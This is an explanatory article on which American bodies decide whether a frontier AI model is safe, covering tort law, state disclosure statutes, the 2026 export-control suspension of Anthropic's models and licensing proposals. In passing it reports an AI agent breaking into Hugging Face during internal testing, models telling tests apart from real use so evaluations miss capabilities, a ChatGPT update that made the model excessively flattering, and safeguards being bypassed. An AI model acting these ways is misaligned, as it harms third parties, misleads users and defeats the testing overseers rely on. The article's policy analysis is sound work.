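# Who decides whether a frontier AI model is safe: regulators, courts or juries

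## The bodies that can rule on a model's safety

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When people disagree about whether one is safe, the law may give the decision to a government agency, a private auditor, a judge or a jury. In the United States, several of these bodies can rule on the same model at different times and reach different conclusions.

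Suppose a developer finishes a new model and lends it to a federal testing office. The office tries it on cyberattack tasks, finds nothing alarming and tells the developer so, and the developer releases the model. Four months later a criminal gets around the safeguards and uses the model to write a computer worm, which wipes the records of a trucking company in Ohio. The company loses $30 million. The case is imaginary, but lawyers take cases like it seriously: van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, described a similar worm and thought it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing American law. (In their version the developer had released the model without careful testing or reasonably effective safeguards, which makes the victim's job a good deal easier.)

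The testing office ruled first, but in late 2026 its view has no legal force, whether it finds a model safe or unsafe. The real office of this kind, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In May 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering a rule that would require government clearance for some models before release. Under such a rule, the office would grant or refuse a licence to release those models.

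An auditor may check whether a developer follows its own published safety plan. If satisfied, the auditor issues a certificate, a finding that a model or a developer meets some standard. The developer may or may not need one to release the model.

After the worm, an agency can act again if a statute lets it pull the model from use or seek a fine. The trucking company can also sue. A judge then decides whether the law allows the suit, which depends largely on whether the developer could have foreseen this sort of misuse. If the suit goes ahead, a jury decides whether the developer took adequate care. The testing office's report would be evidence at the trial and would probably help the developer a lot. But the jurors could accept all of it and still conclude that the developer should have done more in the four months after release.

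### Which models count

"Frontier model" has no single legal definition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, sets financial thresholds. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), training must have cost over $100 million at US cloud prices, and an operator offering the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

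A law's criteria for coverage determine whether an agency can act at all. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. Two members of Congress responded two days later by introducing the Kill Switch bill, which covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The bill apparently would not have given the government any power over this breach.

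A jury can rule on a model's safety however much computing power its developer uses, because everyone has a general duty under American law to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property.

### What an agency does

An agency is a part of the executive government that has only the powers a legislature gives it by statute. The usual powers are writing rules, granting approvals, issuing orders and seeking penalties, and the FRONTIER Act contains all four.

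The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes a bill under which a new Under Secretary of Commerce would write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, after publishing a draft and taking public comment. The same official would license auditors, known in the bill as independent verification organizations. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a developer that defied such an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer would have to publish a report on a new model by the time it deploys it, but would not need anyone's approval to deploy it.

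### Judges and juries

A trial court hears witnesses, reviews documents and gives judgment. If there is a jury, the judge decides questions of law, such as whether the developer owed the trucking company a duty, which experts may testify and how to explain "reasonable care" to the jury. The jury decides the disputed facts, including whether the developer took reasonable care and how much money the victim should get.

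Jurors are ordinary residents of the area and need no knowledge of AI. A federal civil jury has six to twelve members and normally has to be unanimous. In California, where people have brought many of the current suits against OpenAI, only three-quarters of the jurors have to agree. Jurors answer the questions on a form and usually give no reasons. The Seventh Amendment to the Constitution guarantees a jury in most federal suits for money, and nearly every state constitution has its own guarantee.

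A judge decides the facts if both sides give up the jury or if the plaintiff wants only a court order and no money. A federal judge who does this must state the findings and the reasons for them, which makes the decision easier to challenge on appeal than a jury's verdict. An appeal court reads the trial record and hears no witnesses. It corrects mistakes of law but mostly accepts the facts found at trial, and it lets a jury's verdict stand unless no reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence.

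Courts also review agency decisions, without a jury. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could challenge an emergency order before a federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., and then before an appeals court.

Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the vast majority of viable injury claims settle before judgment, and that the rest can take years. A jury's view of a model's safety will therefore matter mainly as something the lawyers on each side try to predict when they negotiate a settlement.

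### Stopping conduct and paying for harm

Anyone deciding before release whether a model is safe has to predict what it might do when millions of people use it, most of whom will try things that no tester thought of. A decision after harm concerns one loss and the events that led to it, so the decision-maker has much more information about a much narrower question. Fines don't fit neatly into either category, because a regulator can seek one when a developer has broken a rule but nobody has been hurt. An injured person can win damages even from a developer that broke no specific rule.

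(The line between "before release" and "after harm" is also less clean than it sounds. The Hugging Face breach did its harm before any release, and one of the cases that van der Merwe and colleagues imagined in 2024 was a worm that escapes from a developer's own test environment.)

Damages are money that a court orders the defendant to pay to the person it injured. They normally aim to compensate for the loss, though a court can add punitive damages for especially bad conduct. Damages don't directly take a model out of use. For that, a plaintiff needs a judge to grant an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Statutes can give agencies a similar power. A "halt order" is an order of either kind that suspends or restricts a model. These orders matter most where the possible harm is very large, because a company can't pay more than it has, so its potential loss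 from damages stops growing once the harm is large enough to bankrupt it.

Plaintiffs can seek both damages and restrictions on a model in one suit. In October 2026 the parents of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that conversations with ChatGPT contributed to his death. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they want damages and restrictions on children's access to ChatGPT until its safety has been independently verified. If the case reaches trial, a jury could decide on the damages and a judge on the restrictions. If the judge granted the restrictions, the independent verifier would then decide whether ChatGPT was safe.

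Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, announced two other suits against OpenAI in the same court on the same day. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists another pending suit, over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It also reports that in an earlier suicide case, OpenAI denied the allegations and blamed the user's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. None of these suits is about catastrophic risk, but the trucking company's case would also depend on foreseeability and misuse.

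### Who has to prove what

The party with the burden of proof must persuade the decision-maker, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In a civil suit, the plaintiff has this burden and must show that the claim is more likely than not to be true, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. This is far below the "beyond reasonable doubt" standard of a criminal trial. For punitive damages, many states, including California, require "clear and convincing" evidence, which falls between the two.

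The trucking company would have to show that the developer was careless, that the carelessness caused the loss, and how big the loss was. Causation looks like the hardest to prove, because the criminal might have done the same damage with a different model or with none, and many victims will never learn that AI was involved. The standard of proof is also all or nothing. If the jurors think it 55% likely that the developer's carelessness caused the loss, the company gets its full $30 million, but at 45% it gets nothing.

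Jurors apply the test to each point separately, so a company suing a developer can win even when its points are unlikely to all be true. Suppose jurors put the chance that the developer was careless at 60%, and the chance that such carelessness caused the loss at 60% too. The company has proved both points and wins, but if the two are independent, the chance that both are true is only 36%.

In agency proceedings, the burden of proof can fall on either side. An applicant for a licence normally has to show that it meets the test, but under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Evidence about what a new model can do is often limited, so who bears the burden may decide the outcome. If the evidence leaves doubt, a licensing system keeps the model off the market, whereas in a damages suit the victim bears the loss.

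### State law, federal law and Europe

Most American damages law is state law. Each of the 50 states has its own tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, which judges have built up case by case and legislatures can change. Federal courts also apply state law in ordinary injury suits. Courts could therefore rule differently on the same model depending on which state's law applies. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect a similar split over liability for misuse by third parties, because states already disagree about whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings.

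Congress can preempt, or override, state law, including the right to sue for damages under it, but it has not done so for frontier models. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order alone cannot repeal a state statute.

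European Union member states rarely use juries in civil cases. Even Ireland, which kept them for longer than most, stopped using them for ordinary injury claims in 1988. Professional judges decide whether a developer was at fault and give written reasons. In some countries, including France, the appeal court can re-examine the facts.

### The position in early December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier models (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2 December 2026). Federal safeguards are largely voluntary, but California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Competing bills in Congress include the FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act, a bill to ban superintelligence and two that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects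 For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would not override stricter state laws, but as of 29 November she had released only an outline. Any bill that has not passed by early January lapses with the old Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). President Trump can still veto what they pass (McQue, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, 2026). If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so it would need at least eleven senators from outside the Democrats' 56. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has said he hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee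 on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

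## What "safe" means to each decision-maker

Whether or not these bills pass, American law will keep using more than one test of whether a model is safe. A decision-maker may have to determine whether the model poses a catastrophic risk, whether the developer's safety plan is adequate, whether the developer followed the plan, whether the developer took reasonable care, or whether the product had a design defect. A developer can meet four of these tests and fail the fifth, even though people use the word "safe" for a favorable finding on any of them.

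| Finding | What the decision-maker judges | At what time | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No catastrophic risk | The model, with its safeguards | At the decision, looking forward | Capability tests, attempts to defeat the safeguards, forecasts of misuse |
| Adequate safety plan | A document | Usually before or around release | The plan's text, the regulator's minimum requirements, expert opinion |
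| Plan followed | The developer's conduct, compared with its plan | Over some past period | Logs, test records, interviews with staff |
| Reasonable care | The developer's conduct, compared with what a careful developer would have done | When the developer acted, given what it knew or should have known | Internal emails, test reports, industry practice, experts |
| No design defect | The product's design | In most states, at the time of sale; in California, with hindsight | Alternative designs and their costs, or sometimes just the accident and the jurors' own experience |

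### Judging the model and judging the plan

A finding about catastrophic risk is a forecast of how likely a very large harm is, and it doesn't cover smaller harms, however likely they are. Several statutes set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The European Union's AI Act has a related category, the general-purpose model "with systemic risk". The category depends on what a model can do, not on its intended use (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model using criteria such as benchmark results, autonomy and the number of business users, though Kierans and colleagues find it unclear when the Commission would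 do so. The category gives a model's developer extra duties but doesn't mean that the model is unsafe.

Whether a safety plan is adequate depends on what the plan says, so someone could check it against the minimum requirements the FRONTIER Act calls for without running the model. A good plan can cover a model that later turns out to be dangerous, because much of the plan describes what the developer will do if it finds a problem.

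Whether the developer followed its plan is probably the easiest thing to check, because an auditor can compare the plan with the logs, but it may also be the least informative. A developer can fully comply with a plan that promises only one afternoon of testing. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japanese nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that serious safety problems had persisted despite formal compliance. A developer could also break its plan without making anybody less safe, for example by skipping a promised test because it had found a better one.

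### Reasonable care and the Hand formula

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of case law by the American Law Institute, lists the main considerations (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*): the foreseeable likelihood that the conduct would cause harm, the foreseeable severity of that harm, and the burden of preventing or reducing it.

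Judge Learned Hand had already put these considerations into algebra in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the barge Anna C broke loose in New York Harbor, drifted against a tanker whose propeller made a hole in her, and sank with a cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but the barge's attendant had left the evening before and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The court had to decide whether her owner was careless to leave her unattended. Hand wrote P for the probability that a barge would break away, L for the injury if it did, and B for the burden of adequate precautions. An owner who omits the precautions is liable if

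B < P × L

Hand didn't put any numbers in. He reasoned that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, that an attendant must be able to go ashore sometimes, and that this harbour in wartime was busy enough to need someone aboard during working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. (There was no jury. A trial judge had found the facts.)

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful comparison is between the cost of one precaution and the reduction in expected loss that it brings. If P₀ is the probability of harm without the precaution and P₁ the probability with it, reasonable care requires the precaution when

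B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

It's not obvious which costs belong in B. Perry (2024) imagined a bus driver who could slow down at a cost of $50 and spare pedestrians $500 in expected injuries, so not slowing down looks careless. But if the passengers are medical staff on their way to a hospital, and the delay costs $480 in lost medical care, slowing down costs $530 in all and isn't worth it. According to Perry, the traditional rule ignores the lost care, so the driver is still liable for not slowing down. AI safeguards cause similar losses. A filter that blocks questions about malware will also block some people who defend hospital computers, and a regulator might count that loss where a jury would not.

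Courts also keep the inquiry fairly narrow. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects AI suits to turn on whether the developer used well-established safety practices, not on whether it was reasonable to build that kind of model at all. If he is right, a jury in a negligence case will rarely consider whether the model should have been built, which is the first question for a regulator of catastrophic risk.

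Following established practice isn't a complete defence, though. Kierans and colleagues recall a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio. Tugs commonly had none, but the court reasoned that a radio cost very little compared with the cargo. There may also be little established practice to follow. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) objected to relying on negligence law so early, partly because norms around AI are still forming. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, so "industry practice" is whatever they do, and plaintiffs will probably rely heavily on the tugboat case.

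### Defective design

If a court treats a model as a product, a victim can also challenge its design. Under the products liability part of the Restatement (Third), which the Iowa Supreme Court (2006) follows, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Lawyers call this the risk-utility test, and courts apply it as of the time the product was on sale.

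The rule for defective designs is very close to negligence. Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, explain that the rule they drafted restates Hand's formula, with the alternative design as the precaution. They kept the word "negligence" out of the rule because many courts were attached to strict liability (liability without fault) and might have rejected the whole text. They also report that in the overwhelming majority of states, a design claim reaches the jury only if the victim has plausible proof of a reasonable alternative. They were reviewing their own work and concluded that "we got it right the first time", so it seems fair to give their account slightly less weight.

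In an AI case, the victim therefore has to propose a safer version of the model. Arguing that frontier models as a group do more harm than good won't help, because, according to Twerski and Henderson, American courts have never imposed liability on that basis. Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, the safer version must have been both technically possible and reasonable in the circumstances.

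California has different rules, which matter because many of the suits against OpenAI are there. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), falling lumber injured a man as he scrambled away from a loader that seemed to be tipping over. The Supreme Court of California held that a victim can prove a design defect in either of two ways.

Under California's risk-benefit test, once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors can weigh how serious and likely the danger was against whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and any disadvantages it would have had for consumers. They judge the product in hindsight, so a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution can still lose.

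Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), the Supreme Court of California restricted this test to cases where jurors' everyday experience supports such expectations. The driver in that case broke both ankles when another car hit her Camaro and a front wheel collapsed towards her feet. People expect a car not to explode at a traffic light, but they have no particular expectations about how a wheel bracket should behave in an angled collision. Where the test does apply, the manufacturer can't defend itself with expert evidence about the design's risks and benefits.

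A plaintiff can lose by relying on the wrong test. In *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a California Court of Appeal case, a two-year-old climbed into his mother's new car, put it in gear and drove it into her. She relied only on the consumer expectations test. The trial judge thought she "may be right" that the car was defective, but ended the case before the jury could decide, because ordinary consumers had no settled expectations about such an unusual safety system. The appeal court agreed that the test didn't apply.

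A product's complexity doesn't by itself rule out the test, under the case law collected in Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*. Parents who allege that a chatbot encouraged their child's suicide could argue that no ordinary user expects that of a homework helper. The trucking company from the earlier example would find the test much harder to use, since hardly anyone knows how well a model should resist a determined criminal.

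### A $2 million precaution

Suppose a developer could have spent $2 million on better monitoring of its users, and this would have cut the chance of a $400 million loss from 2% to 1%. The expected loss would have fallen by $4 million, from $8 million to $4 million. The monitoring would have cost less than that, so by Hand's formula the developer was negligent not to do it.

Suppose a regulator with a $1 billion threshold had examined the model before release. If the worst the model could plausibly do was cause a purely financial loss of $400 million, the regulator was right to clear it. The jury is also right to find negligence. The regulator ruled on whether the model could cause a certain level of harm, and the jury ruled on whether the developer should have bought one precaution.

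(The victim might still not collect. The monitoring would have prevented only half of such losses, so on these numbers alone there is a 50% chance that its absence caused this one, and the victim needs more than 50%.)

The two findings could both hold even if the loss were $2 billion. The monitoring would then save $20 million in expected losses, so leaving it out would be even more careless. But a regulator could still decline to call a 2% chance an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the FRONTIER Act would require for an emergency order.

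A regulator and a jury truly conflict only if they answer the same question. Suppose a statute requires developers to adopt any precaution that costs less than the expected loss it prevents. The regulator reads the test reports on the monitoring system and concludes that it would cut the chance of the $400 million loss only from 2% to 1.8%. That reduction is worth $800,000, so the regulator rules that the developer needn't spend the $2 million. After the loss, jurors read the same reports, conclude that the monitoring would have cut the chance to 1%, and find the developer negligent for leaving it out. The regulator and the jury can't both be right about the monitoring, so the law needs a rule about whose finding counts.

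A regulator and a jury will rarely see identical evidence. Jurors know that the loss happened, and they may hear what the developer learned after the regulator ruled. The burden of proof can also differ, so the two could reach different conclusions from evenly balanced reports without either making a mistake.

### What model evaluations can prove

In the $400 million example, the monitoring is worth buying if it cuts the risk by more than half a percentage point. Nobody can measure the risk from a frontier model that finely. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. It shows whether the model did something under certain conditions, and an expert then has to estimate from that how likely harm is with millions of real users.

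Whether testers find a way around a model's safeguards depends on how hard they try. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared the safeguards of two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards and more than seven hours for the other's. Testers who gave up after an hour would have passed the model that took seven. If the developer's safety plan promised only to "test the safeguards", an auditor might find full compliance whether the testers stopped after one hour or continued for more than seven. A jury, however, could decide that a careful developer would have tested for longer than an hour.

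More effort may not be enough if models behave differently under test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of experts, warned that models were increasingly distinguishing tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. This also makes it harder to judge whether a developer's plan is adequate. If the developer promises stronger security once a model reaches a certain score, the promise is unreliable when the test understates what the model can do.

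Testers also have to choose whether to leave the safeguards on. Testing without them shows what a thief or an insider could do with the model. Testing with them shows what a customer could do, which is closer to what a jury needs in a design-defect case, so neither test can replace the other. Testing the version on sale may also reveal little about what happens inside the company. The Hugging Face breach in July 2026, for example, involved an unreleased model. Kierans and colleagues had warned a year earlier that developers might use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, with extra permissions and out of regulators' sight.

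Developers also change models after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later explained that its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. A certificate for the previous version would have been poor evidence that the updated one was safe. In a negligence suit, the testers' unease might be the most important evidence, because it would help show that the developer could have foreseen a problem. A design-defect suit would raise the difficult question of what counts as the "time of sale" for a service that its developer keeps changing.

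Under the risk-utility test, the victim may need evidence about a safer model that nobody has built. The developer could train and test one, but the victim almost certainly can't. In most states the lack of this evidence hurts the victim's case, but in California it can hurt the developer's, because the burden of proof shifts to the developer.

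## Deciding before release: disclosure, testing and licences

Before a model goes on sale, its developer holds nearly all the evidence about its safety. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest developers publish some of it. None of these laws requires an official to decide whether a model is safe.

### State disclosure laws

California's SB 53 came first, and its duties began in January 2026. Like the FRONTIER Act, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires these developers to publish and follow a safety plan that describes how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what they do about that risk, and how they use outside testers. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish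 a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They must send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

The law lets developers choose their own risk thresholds without anyone's approval, and it doesn't set a level of risk at which release becomes illegal. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer breaks its plan, fails to file a report or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

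A developer can still restrict itself by accident. If it promises in its plan not to release a model that fails a certain test, it breaks the law by releasing that model. But it can change the plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York nearly went further. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of serious harm, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). A court would presumably have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, much as a jury does in a negligence case.

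The ban never took effect. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she signed it after the legislature agreed to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which she signed in March, repealed the whole text and replaced it with a version close to California's. The maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

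The new version of the Act includes a rule that resembles licensing but doesn't depend on whether a model is safe. From January 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and doesn't have to mention safety. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for a company with revenue of more than $500 million. The office that receives the statements can require more reporting, but the Act doesn't let it turn a developer away because its model is dangerous.

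Illinois copied most of this in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and added a yearly independent audit.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (amended) | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Safety plan compulsory from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
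| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Disclosure statement needed to operate | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Official approval needed to release | No | No | No |

Developers don't seem to find these laws very threatening. According to Mondaq, OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and published a governance plan designed to fit all three statutes.

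### Federal testing under the June 2026 order

The federal government started with an even lighter approach. In May 2026 President Trump was about to sign an order under which developers could voluntarily share new models with the government for up to 90 days before release. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) describes how he dropped it hours before the ceremony, after objections from Silicon Valley. On 2 June he signed a version with a window of up to 30 days.

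Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), federal agencies develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can help the government choose those partners.

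The order sets no pass mark and attaches no penalty to a bad result. The director decides how capable a model is, not whether its safeguards are good enough. The order doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control. If the government has said nothing after 30 days, the developer can go ahead.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licence. This limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. The order preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days after Trump signed the order.

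### The June suspension

On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the developer of Claude. His letter required a licence before any foreign national could use the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule applied even inside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

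The department was relying on export-control law, under which it can tell a company by private letter that a particular export now needs a licence. This "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Commerce had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

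It's doubtful that the law extends this far. After Bloomberg published the letter, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners of every nationality. The letter also didn't identify any military-intelligence use.

The larger problem is that letting someone use a model online may not be an export. The user gets answers but never receives the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and had said that potential access to a technology doesn't by itself count as releasing it.

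The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a foreign company asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that people can sometimes work out an ordinary program's source code from the version that computers run, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export.

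Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible. The rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But that argument supports a control on dangerous answers much better than a ban on all foreign use. In January the House had also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

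Nobody has published a safety test. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the export control as a last resort. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

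Both accounts could be largely true, because Sacks was describing how much harm Fable could help someone do, while Anthropic was describing how much harm it added beyond what competitors' models already made possible. A written standard would have to choose one of these measures. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, which is hard to explain if the test was capability alone. Anthropic's refusal might explain the different treatment, but so might its long-running dispute with the Pentagon. Lutnick's letter doesn't settle the question, since it didn't mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo.

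On 26 June Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). This looks like a safety determination by a federal official, though without published criteria. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the controls entirely, and Fable returned with stricter safeguards.

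A court could have reviewed the order, but only narrowly. The Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge an unreasonable agency decision in court. Anthropic could still have argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but showing that the evidence about the safeguards was weak would not have been enough to win.

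The company Legion Legaltech sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, arguing among other things that online access isn't a "release" of technology. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. Anthropic had meanwhile negotiated in private. Members of Congress also wrote to Commerce, asking it to identify its legal authority and raising concerns about how it evaluated models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

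### A licence in all but name?

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but they didn't publish it.

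The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing without any authority from Congress. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president can now decide in secret who gets a new model and when, and could use this power to reward allies or to demand changes to what models say.

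The libertarian Cato Institute, which usually opposes this kind of regulation, reached a similar conclusion. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and thought it might be worse than an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He dislikes the FDA's approach, but the agency at least has to tie its decisions to specific risks, give reasons and allow appeals. He says the government justified the Anthropic order with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation.

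Three models from two companies is a small sample. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two newest models in one evening. A voluntary request works much like a licence if the company expects to lose its product by refusing, and after June that was reasonable to expect. The main difference is that an applicant for a real licence can find out what it has to prove.

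### Proposals for real licences

A licensing law also has to specify what happens if the agency doesn't answer. Until 2016, an American company could start making a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency took no action during a 90-day review. Congress then changed the law so that the company can't start until the agency makes a decision.

Whether an agency's silence counts as refusal or approval would matter a lot for AI. Analysts expect about 30 models above the 10²⁶ threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq. Suppose an agency can properly examine ten models a year and developers submit 30. The other 20 would wait in a queue, including any that are safe, if silence counted as refusal, and would go on sale unexamined if it counted as approval.

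Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Under their bill, the Department of Energy would run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

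This condition on release requires the developer to show only that it cooperated, not that its model is safe. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could apparently release a model that did terribly in the tests. It also sets no deadline for the tests. If the department never tested a model, a developer that had supplied everything required could argue that it had complied. The department could reply that taking part means waiting for the tests to finish. On that reading, it could block a release by never finishing them. Within about a year, the department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, so full licensing might come later.

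The same two senators had been more direct in 2023, when they published an outline for an independent body that would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. To keep a licence, a developer would have had to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. The developer would have carried the burden of proof, but mostly for claims about its own procedures. The outline didn't cover what would happen if the licensing body failed to answer an application.

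An earlier academic paper, Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), proposed an agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until their developers had proved in trials that they were safe and effective. If the agency did not act, the algorithm would stay off the market. This is the strictest of the designs and the hardest for a general-purpose model to meet, because nobody can run trials of every use people will find for it.

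Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) proposed letting companies sell AI without approval. A developer that proved to an agency that its system was safe would get a certificate, and victims would then have to prove negligence. A developer without a certificate would be liable for harm even if it had been careful. A developer whose application was never answered could therefore still sell its system, but with a much larger legal risk.

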